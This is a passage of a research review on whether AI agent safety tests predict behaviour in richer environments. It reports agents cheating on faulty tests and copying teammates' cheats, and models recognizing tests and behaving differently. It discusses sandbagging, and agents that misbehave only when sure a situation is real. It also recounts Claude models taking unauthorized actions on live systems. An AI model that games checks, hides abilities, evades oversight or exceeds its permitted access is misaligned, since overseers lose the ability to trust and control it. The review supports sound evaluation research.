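This suggests that map-reduce lowered scores by altering the questions rather than by making the models less careful. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the 7.3-point drop came from the missing options, because its workers always had the full question. A simple change of format would also have had the opposite effect on bias and sycophancy, where open-ended questions made models look safer. Scores may fall when the last step converts free answers back into a choice.

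The effects also differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaged over these two models, the effect would be a 1-point improvement. Llama 4's result also goes against the gridworld principle that agents that do badly in a simple setting will do badly in a more complex one. When asked directly, none of the six models avoided sycophancy more than 49% of the time, but Llama 4 did much better with map-reduce.

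Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which could have affected that model's results, but the overall map-reduce effect remained when that model was excluded. A bigger limitation for predicting real use is that every task was a question with a gradable answer. The models had no mailbox to search or files to delete, so the experiment tests the effect of a scaffold without a rich environment.

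### Real tools and simulated colleagues

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) tests agents in a much richer environment. Its 356 tasks run in a sandbox with a real browser, file system and command line, plus local copies of workplace websites. Language models play colleagues and customers, some of whom try to manipulate the agent. In one task, a fired employee asks the agent to make a private code project public, and several models did so.

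Testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 only on openly harmful requests would have made it look much safer than it was in ordinary work. It behaved unsafely in 30% of tasks where the user had a malicious goal, but in 85.7% of tasks where the user meant no harm and the danger lay in how the agent did the work. For example, an agent asked to connect a program to an online service might put the secret access key directly in the code.

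In 35% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model, agents failed before they reached the risk, at a step such as logging in or downloading a file. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left these runs out when they calculated rates of unsafe behavior. Counting the runs as safe would have lowered the rates most for the least capable agents.

### Looking safe by failing

*How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) directly varied the complexity of harmful tasks. Its benchmark, OASIS, has 375 tasks at three levels of complexity, measured by how many tool calls each task needs. The tasks also vary in how well they conceal their harmful purpose.

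Agents refused less often when the purpose was better hidden. Complexity had no consistent effect, and many models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, refused more often at the highest level of complexity than at the lowest. Ma and colleagues call this the "Complexity Paradox". They think agents can look safer on harder tasks because they can't carry them out, and some of these failures show up as refusals. If so, the apparent safety will disappear as agents become more capable.

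*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result in web agents. In WASP, a test in which attackers hide instructions in web pages, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP's builders call this "security by incompetence". Of the 40 benchmarks the paper reviews, 24 measure only safety and not whether the agent can do useful work, so they would miss the difference between an agent that resists an attack and one that is unable to complete it.

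Ma and colleagues also ran the OASIS tasks with the correct tool supplied at each step, so the agent didn't have to choose one. Every model refused more often. GPT-5's refusal rate rose from 78% to 91%, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking's rose from 27% to 70%. Ma and colleagues conclude that having to choose tools weakens safety. But supplying the tool may also have made the harm easier to recognize, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

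Models can also refuse after starting a task. GPT-5 refused 19% of the harmful tasks before starting, but stopped partway through another 57%. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused 72% before starting and 2% later. An evaluator who looked only at the first response would have concluded that Qwen was far safer, even though the two models refused almost equally often overall. GPT-5 also completed a smaller share of the harmful steps, 14% compared with 24% for Qwen.

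### Attempting harm and completing it

Suppose a stranger writes to the office assistant and asks for a customer's payment records. The records leak only if the agent reaches the request, tries to send them and succeeds. The probability of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(reach) × P(attempt | reach) × P(complete | attempt),

where the vertical bar means "given". The table uses invented numbers.

| Agent and environment | Reaches the request | Attempts to send the records | Completes the attempt | Harm per run |
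|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, small sandbox | 100% | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Old model, live account | 60% | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| New model, live account | 95% | 30% | 90% | 26% |

The old model causes less harm in the live account than in the sandbox because it often gets lost in the larger mailbox or can't find the records. Once it reaches the request, though, it is twice as likely to attempt the harm in the live account as in the sandbox. In the live account, the new model is less willing than the old one to send the records, but it causes more than twice as much harm because it is better at the work. A developer who had recorded only completed harm would not have predicted this increase.

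Vijayvargiya and colleagues' results show a similar contrast. For each run, a language model judged whether the agent did or attempted anything unsafe, and a program checked whether the agent left an unsafe change in the environment, such as a deleted file. The middle two columns cover only runs in which the agent reached the risk.

| Model | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe change found by the program | Failed before the risk |
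|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 33% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 32% | 43% |

Of the seven models tested, o3-mini had the highest rate of unsafe behavior according to the judge but the lowest according to the program. Across all tasks, including those where the agent never reached the risk, the judge rated o3-mini's behavior unsafe in about 41%, and the program detected an unsafe change in about 18%. For GPT-5, both figures were about 34%. Incompetence probably explains part of the gap between o3-mini's two figures, but the program also misses harms that leave no detectable change, such as abusive content.

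The judge did not reliably distinguish failure from unsafe behavior. Human experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and rated 72% unsafe, compared with 36% for the judge. The judge also classified 42% of runs as failing before the agent reached the risk, compared with 21% for the experts. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore treat their unsafe rates as lower bounds.

### One agent and a team of nine

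A richer environment may also contain other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine agents that all ran on the same model. A manager split the team's work among eight programmers, who could not message one another.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. No program could meet both requirements for the patients provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Another task was to build a news recommender, where the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

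Single-agent results predicted team results poorly. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap on one task also did not predict the gap on the other. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

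Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Averaged across models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but the difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviors. The language model that labeled the behaviors had to support its labels with quotations, but it knew each run's final result, which could have influenced them. The explanation also worked less well for the news task.

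The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. If these results hold for other tasks, a safety score depends on how a team divides responsibility as well as on which model it uses. The study covers only Claude models.

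### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Agents can also pick up unsafe behavior from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to cheat to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to teamwork itself. Single agents that received this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

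Teammates' behavior did affect whether agents cheated in later rounds. Among agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating was less common when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

The number of agents alone had little effect on cheating. In teams of 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. In networks of 256 where Vaid had planted one cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer testing how an agent will behave in a company full of other agents therefore needs to control what those agents do as well as how many there are.

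Exposure to cheating may also change which of two models looks safer. With no accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 17%. After one accepted cheat, the rates were 86% and 58%. With 78 runs per condition, the difference before exposure could be chance, but the difference afterward is too large for that. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. At least in this setting, its good behavior when working alone carried over to a team.

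Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The effect did not appear on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

### One set of scenarios, two test environments

Before attributing a difference in results between two environments to complexity, an evaluator needs to know how much results vary between environments of similar complexity. A joint test by the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes gives some idea of this variation. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes 12 scenarios, six designed by each institute, in which an agent must do routine work without exposing private information. Each institute built its own version of all 12 and ran the same three models ten times per scenario.

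The institutes shared the scoring criteria and used the same language model to judge the runs and play the user. Their software differed, as did the way the agent talked to the user. Singapore used copies of tools, while Korea connected some scenarios to live services. A run counted as fully safe or fully correct if it met every applicable criterion.

| Scenarios | Model | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea |
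|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 52% | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| | B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| | C | 55% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Korea's six | A | 46% | 40% | 71% | 70% |
| | B | 60% | 53% | 75% | 67% |
| | C | 37% | 38% | 65% | 50% |

The safety results agreed fairly well. No model's rate of fully safe runs differed by more than 8 percentage points between the institutes, and Model B was the safest in every comparison. Models A and C swapped ranks on Singapore's scenarios, but with about 60 runs each, this could be chance.

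The institutes agreed less about how well the agents did the work. On Singapore's scenarios, Model B had the highest share of fully correct runs in Singapore's environment and the lowest in Korea's, a drop of 23 points. Two teams working from the same scenarios got results this far apart, so a similar gap between a simple test and a complex one may not come from complexity.

Some kinds of failure appeared in both environments. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands confidential information about the supplier. In both environments, Models A and C handled the delivery question well but met only about half of the safety criteria, while Model B met all of them. An evaluator could have used either environment to learn which models gave in to this kind of pressure.

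Baek and colleagues also tracked how often an agent never reached the step that a safety criterion assessed. For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, this happened for 2% of criteria in Singapore's environment and 13% in Korea's. They left these cases out of the safety scores, so the two environments did not test the model on exactly the same risks. In a flight-booking scenario, an agent showed evaluation awareness when it decided that it was in a demo and made up a reservation.

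### Twelve models on four benchmarks

While the institutes compared versions of the same scenarios, Li and colleagues tested whether twelve models ranked similarly on four different benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Whether the agent carries out harmful requests | The user |
| AgentDojo | Whether it follows instructions hidden in its data | The environment |
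| InjecAgent | Whether it follows instructions hidden in its data | The environment |
| ODCV-Bench | Whether it breaks rules to reach a performance target | The incentives in the task |

They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1. To calculate it, one adds up the ranks that each model received. If the benchmarks agree, some models have low totals and others have high ones. If the benchmarks disagree, the totals are similar. For m benchmarks and n models without ties,

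W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)],

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total.

For example, suppose four benchmarks rank three models. If all four put A first, B second and C third, their ranks total 4, 8 and 12. The average total is 8, so S = 16 + 0 + 16 = 32 and W = 12 × 32 / (16 × 24) = 1. If two benchmarks rank the models A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A, every total is 8, so S and W are both 0.

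Li and colleagues found W = 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, meaning that random rankings would produce at least this much agreement about 94% of the time. With m = 4 benchmarks, random rankings give a W of 0.25 on average, so the observed agreement was slightly lower than chance would usually produce. It corresponds to an average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, (mW − 1)/(m − 1), of about −0.2. With twelve models, W would have had to reach about 0.45 to be significant at the 5% level.

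This disagreement is good evidence against using any one of these benchmarks as a general safety ranking, but it isn't evidence that they fail to predict behavior in richer environments, because they test different risks. In the example where W is 0, suppose the two benchmarks that rank model A highest test resistance to hidden instructions, and the two that rank model C highest test refusal of harmful requests. In live accounts, A might be the best at resisting hidden instructions and C the best at refusing harmful requests. Each benchmark's ranking could then hold in live accounts, even though the four benchmarks show no overall agreement.

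Comparing AgentDojo with InjecAgent comes closer to testing transfer, because both measure resistance to hidden instructions and Li and colleagues class AgentDojo's environment as more realistic. But W combines all four benchmarks, so it doesn't show how closely the results from these two agree. If they disagreed, the reason could be their different tasks and attacks rather than the difference in realism.

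Li and colleagues report a broader pattern across published benchmarks, in which more realistic environments tend to produce higher rates of unsafe behavior for similar risks. Safety weakening with complexity would produce this pattern, but the same problem applies here because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring. Only 5 of the 40 benchmarks reviewed run agents in containers with real tools or on live systems.

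## What if the agent can tell a test from real use?

An agent may behave worse in a more realistic test because it no longer recognizes that it is being tested. Recognizing a test is called evaluation awareness, and it differs from the other problems with simple tests. A developer can enlarge a test inbox that is too small, but if the agent notices that every customer has an invented address, it may still behave differently than it would in real use, however large the inbox is.

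Suppose an agent does something harmful with probability b₁ when it believes it is in a test and b₀ when it believes the situation is real. It takes a share q of test runs for tests, and a share r of real runs. If this belief is all that affects its behavior, the harm rate is qb₁ + (1 − q)b₀ in the test and rb₁ + (1 − r)b₀ in real use. The gap between them is

G = (q − r)(b₁ − b₀).

Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 90% of test runs and 5% of real uses, and that it causes harm 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its harm rate would be 1.9% in testing and about 9.6% in real use. Adding 50,000 messages to the test inbox would change neither rate if the agent still suspected a test as often. The gap disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't affect what it does. So evaluators need to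 measure both how often agents suspect a test and whether this changes their behavior.

### Detecting a test and mentioning it

The simplest way to measure whether a model can detect a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company.

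The answers depended on the wording of the question. When asked about the likely motivation behind an interaction, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as tests. When asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it classified more than 89% as tests. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on awareness, assuming the models answer honestly, because an agent processing a refund may never consider whether it is being tested.

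*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) measured separately whether GPT-5.2 could recognize a test and whether it mentioned being tested. Fresh copies of the model classified finished conversations as tests or real use. Monitors checked the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and for any reasoning about oversight.

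| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test when asked | Mentions an alignment test unasked | Reasons about oversight unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

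The last two are not alignment tests, so the zeros are unsurprising. When asked, the model could identify every reward-hacking test as an alignment test, but it mentioned this in only 1.2% of runs.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar mismatch in six open-weight models. Each model's internal activity contained a pattern that separated "You are talking to a real user" from "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model, this pattern also helped distinguish real chats from benchmark questions, although it may partly reflect differences in style. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness of being evaluated, and the pattern barely predicted which responses showed such awareness.

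Rare mentions of being tested are therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test. Frequent mentions also cause problems. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Removing these mentions from training data may not help for long. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, describes a small training run that began with examples free of test-aware reasoning. Such reasoning still became more common as training went on.

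### Does recognition change behavior?

To show a causal effect, researchers have to change what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, did this by adding a sentence to each prompt telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation of its behavior. Almost all the models then mentioned testing more often and gave less biased answers. However, being told about the test may have made the models more careful than they would have been if they had only suspected it.

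*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* suppressed a model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity, and the model then behaved as it would in deployment. The experiment shows that the technique can work, but the researchers had trained this model to act differently in tests, so it doesn't show how often ordinary models do this.

The kind of test that a model suspects may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than when it treated them as a test of its safety. This is a correlation, and the requests that looked like safety tests may have been more obviously harmful. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which recreates a security incident involving OpenAI's agents, describes a run in which GLM 5.2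 inferred that it was in a capability test and so tried hacks outside the permitted scope. The paper doesn't present awareness of being tested as the main cause of the behavior it found.

Recognizing a test can therefore make an agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a possible example of an agent looking more dangerous. In Gram, a test for Gemini agents, more realistic environments and fewer nudges toward misbehavior reduced measured sabotage to almost zero. But both changes happened together, so the reduction in nudges alone might explain the result.

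### A safe test and a dangerous deployment

Several posts on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, online forums for AI safety research, argue that evaluators can never remove every difference between a test and real use. Testers have to limit the harm an untrusted agent can do, but a deployed agent must be able to affect the world to be of much use. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* discusses how an agent could exploit this difference. For example, an agent might notice that refunds in the test never reach a bank. Evaluators can't directly measure how well an agent recognizes dangerous situations without putting it in one.

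*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* adds that an agent can pass every test without recognizing any of them. It only has to behave well by default and misbehave when it is sure that a situation is real. Being sure in 1% of high-stakes situations may be enough. Even an agent that can't tell tests from real use at all could misbehave at random in 1 of every 10,000 interactions. It would have about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests, and would then misbehave about 100 times in every million real interactions.

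These arguments concern an agent that has harmful goals, hides them and plans ahead, and they don't show that current agents are like this. One commenter objects that the line between tests and deployment is already blurred. Developers monitor deployed agents and may retrain them, so an agent that knows a situation is real could still expect to get caught misbehaving. But an agent might learn to recognize when nobody is monitoring it.

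*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* suggests using people to estimate what an agent could notice. A team assisted by language models would explore a stand-in for the test and a stand-in for deployment, and try to tell them apart. If they failed, an agent of roughly human ability would probably fail too. This would be expensive, and language models may pick up clues that people miss. One commenter also points out that an agent might wait for the most convincing situation among a billion, which no practical number of trials could cover.

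### Replaying past conversations

Developers can build tests from real use to avoid many of the clues that give a test away. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a chosen user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehavior. When GPT-5.2 replayed conversations from its own deployment, copies of the model classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

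After each release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. Across three releases, the two correlated strongly (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), probably in part because some kinds of misbehavior are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model worked about as well overall as the researchers' predictions.

The replays were more useful when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests made from prompts that had caused trouble before. With GPT-5.4, 11 kinds of misbehavior changed this much, and for 8 of them the replays' estimates were closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change.

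A test can be hard to recognize and still predict poorly. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay software. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, and without them the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

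Replays also can't cover everything a new agent might do. Old conversations don't contain opportunities that arise only when an agent gets new powers. And if a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Simulated tools and monitored trials

Replays are harder for agents that use tools, because each tool's result depends on the state of the files and services at the time. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

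GPT-5.4 then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where guessing would give 50%. But GPT-5.4 only read finished transcripts, whereas an agent can check its surroundings. If the office assistant refunds Ortiz in such a test, the simulator has to invent the bank's confirmation and keep every later account balance consistent with it.

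A developer could instead give the agent a little real power and watch it closely, such as by letting it issue refunds of up to $20 in one live account. The consequences would be real, but the agent could notice the limit, and good behavior with small refunds doesn't show how it would behave if it could issue refunds of $20,000.

In *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Vojta considers an ideal case in which a developer runs N tests for every real use and the agent can't tell them apart. If the agent misbehaves at random, the odds are N to 1 that it first does so in a test. With nine tests per real use, the developer would catch the misbehavior before it happened in real use 90% of the time. Real developers are unlikely to test that often, and some harm becomes visible only later.

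Testing an agent with real access can also cause damage. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorized actions on live systems.

### Mistaking real systems for a test

An agent can also mistake a real situation for a test. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each case, a model was working on a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access open.

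Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a public repository. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from that run one piece at a time, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

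Anthropic then edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original plan, but in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

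Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Whether the model interacted with the company's site depended on whether it thought it had permission. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it did so (67% of reruns, compared with 69%), but a notice forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction lowered it to zero.

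Anthropic later built simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Of the newer models, Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as at least partly fake. The rates may therefore overstate how often the models would act this way if they thought the systems and people were real. The test software also tried to provoke harmful behavior.

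If testers tell an agent that its surroundings are simulated, they can measure how it acts when it believes this. They can't learn whether it would stop believing this in real use, because every test session is simulated. Suppose the office assistant deletes records carelessly in 30% of the sessions it thinks are simulated and 1% of those it thinks are real. If it mistakes one in ten real sessions for a simulation, it will delete records carelessly in 3.9% of real sessions, almost four times the 1% a developer would expect.

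Such mistakes may be more likely because developers train models largely in simulated environments, which Anthropic suggests may incline its models to assume a simulation when they are unsure. Anthropic's earlier tests had also never included a hacking exercise that both lacked a permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out an attack and the safeguards Anthropic turned off for these exercises would be active.

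### Does complexity make a test more convincing?

Adding realistic detail to a test also adds details that can contradict each other. If a customer mentions a refund, the order, the payment, the dates and the earlier messages all have to match. Ten facts form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 100 facts form 4,950. Vojta argues that the evaluator has to keep every pair consistent, while an agent needs to find only a few oddities. A convincing copy of a complex workplace may therefore cost more than any evaluator would spend, and an agent could take complexity as a sign that the situation is real.

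Some evidence supports this. A commenter who builds tests reports that realistic agent tasks are harder to create than realistic chats, and that tasks involving the internet or a computer screen are the hardest. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which the best model scored 0.83 overall at distinguishing tests from real use, and 0.95 on agent tasks (guessing would score 0.5). The agent tasks may have been easier to recognize for other reasons, though.

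The source of the detail probably matters more than the amount. Details copied from real records agree with each other, which may be why OpenAI's simulated tools became more convincing as the simulator got more real data. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also starts from real sessions, for a similar reason, and checks whether the part it adds is less convincing than the original. Invented scenarios can also be made more convincing. When Anthropic updated Petri, its automated testing tool, it found that rewriting implausible scenarios and filtering out unrealistic steps both reduced evaluation awareness.

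A model can still recognize a test in a realistic environment if the task looks like a trap, such as a stranger asking for every customer's payment records. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the effects of environment and task by comparing ordinary tasks in real use, the same tasks in a test environment, and opportunities for sabotage in that environment. If models suspect a test more readily in the second group than in the first, the environment is the cause, and any increase from the second group to the third comes from the task.

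An agent may believe it is in a simulation even when its environment is real and complex. Mythos 5 found several real websites on the internet but still concluded that it was in "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". The agent in the Singapore and Korea tests had far less evidence that its environment was real when it decided its flight booking was a demo.

### Safety tests and ability tests

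An agent's ability to recognize a test is a bigger problem for safety tests than for demonstrations of ability. An agent that knows it is being tested can choose not to leak a customer's records, but that knowledge doesn't let it solve a problem that is too hard for it. The CRUX team told its agent that publishing an iPhone app was an evaluation, and the finished app still shows that the agent could do the work. Such a success is weaker evidence of ability if the agent used its knowledge of the test to cheat.

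The main exception is sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately performs worse than it can. An agent might do this on a test for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A low score on such a test would reassure the developer, but it could mean either that the agent lacks the ability or that it is hiding it.

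## How can simple tests be calibrated against richer environments?

An evaluator calibrates a test by adjusting its scores to match results in the target environment. One method is to make the test environment richer in stages, measure how fast the agent's score falls, and extend the trend. Another is to run some cases in both the test and the target environment and correct for the difference. Either method can go wrong without obvious signs, so the evaluator should predict some results before measuring them.

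### From a sandbox to a live account in six levels

The evaluator first has to specify the target environment, because "real use" is too vague to sample randomly. For the office assistant, the target might be the live accounts of one company's refund team. The evaluator then builds a series of environments between the sandbox and those accounts, adding one complication at a time.

| Level | What it adds |
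|---|---|
| 1 | The basic sandbox: 500 messages, 20 tools that always work, no colleagues |
| 2 | 50,000 messages |
| 3 | 300 tools |
| 4 | Tools that sometimes time out |
| 5 | Simulated colleagues who change records while the agent works |
| 6 | Customers whose requests are unclear or contradictory |

The same requests should appear at every level, so that a change in the score can't come from a change in the tasks. Evaluators also have to check that the requests are still solvable, since a score near zero could mean that they broke the task. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues recommend building solvable tasks that separate stronger agents from weaker ones, and warn against simply making tasks longer.

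Researchers already build such series to train agents. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) describes five levels for agents that play visual games. At the easiest level, the agent gets a text description of what it sees, the game state in text, hints and the full rules. Each further level removes one aid, until only the images and the task description remain. A separate setting changes the size or difficulty of the game itself, so researchers can distinguish the effect of less help from the effect of a harder game.

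*RLVE* (2025), another training system, sets its difficulty levels so that any easier problem is part of a harder one or can be turned into one. For example, a model that can sort 11 numbers can also sort 10, by adding a number smaller than all the others. In an office series, success with a larger account doesn't guarantee success with a smaller one, because the larger account may contain a fact that makes a request easier.

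### Predicting level 6 from levels 1 to 3

Suppose the assistant succeeds on 90% of requests at level 1, 80% at level 2 and 65% at level 3. A straight line through these rates falls by 12.5 points per level and drops below zero by level 9, which is impossible. A common solution is to fit the line to the log-odds instead:

log[p / (1 − p)] = a − b × level,

where p is the success rate. On this scale, a straight line means that each level divides the odds of success by the same number. The odds here are 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and about 1.9 to 1, so each level divides them by about 2.2. Dividing by 2.2 three more times gives odds of about 0.17 to 1, or a success rate of about 15% at level 6.

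The evaluator records this prediction before running level 6. A result of 2% would show that the extrapolation had failed, given enough runs. With 100 runs at each of the first three levels, the 95% interval for the prediction is about 4% to 42%, and an agent with a true rate of 4% could easily succeed only twice in 100 runs at level 6. With 400 runs per level, the interval narrows to about 8% to 26%, and 8 successes in 400 would be far below it.

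These intervals assume that the line is straight, which is hard to justify for this series. Timeouts and unclear requests are different kinds of problem from extra messages, so there is no reason why each should divide the odds by 2.2. The assumption is more plausible if the levels differ in only one quantity, such as inbox size or any of the complexity measures discussed earlier. For example, making the inbox 2.5 times as large at each level would take it from 500 messages to about 49,000 across six levels. Even then, the line would stop being straight at a threshold such as compaction.

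After a failed prediction, the evaluator can run the levels in between. The line predicts 46% success at level 4 and 28% at level 5. If the results are 45% and 4%, the line first fails at level 5, where colleagues begin changing records. The evaluator can then add colleagues directly to level 1. If success there falls only from 90% to 85%, colleagues have little effect by themselves and must be interacting with one of the other complications.

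*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports a similar pattern in MiniHack, a set of small game worlds. Adding locked doors, monsters or lava to a two-room task made it harder for agents to learn, and with all of them present, the agents made no progress. These agents were still learning, so the result may not apply to fully trained agents, but it is a reason not to predict performance on the hardest level from the separate effect of each complication.

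### When one agent declines faster than another

If complexity divides every agent's odds by the same number, the agents' lines are parallel and their ranking never changes. If some agents decline faster, the lines can cross. Statisticians call this an interaction between agent and complexity, and it can reveal that a ranking won't transfer even when the same agent wins at every level tested. In this invented example, agent A is the assistant from the previous section:

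| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (predicted) | Level 6 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 65% | 46% | 15% |
| B | 80% | 72% | 63% | 53% | 32% |

A scores higher than B on all three tests, but their lines cross just after level 3, and by level 6 the model predicts that B will succeed twice as often as A. With 100 runs per agent at each level, the difference between the two slopes is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. With 400 runs, that ratio rises to about three.

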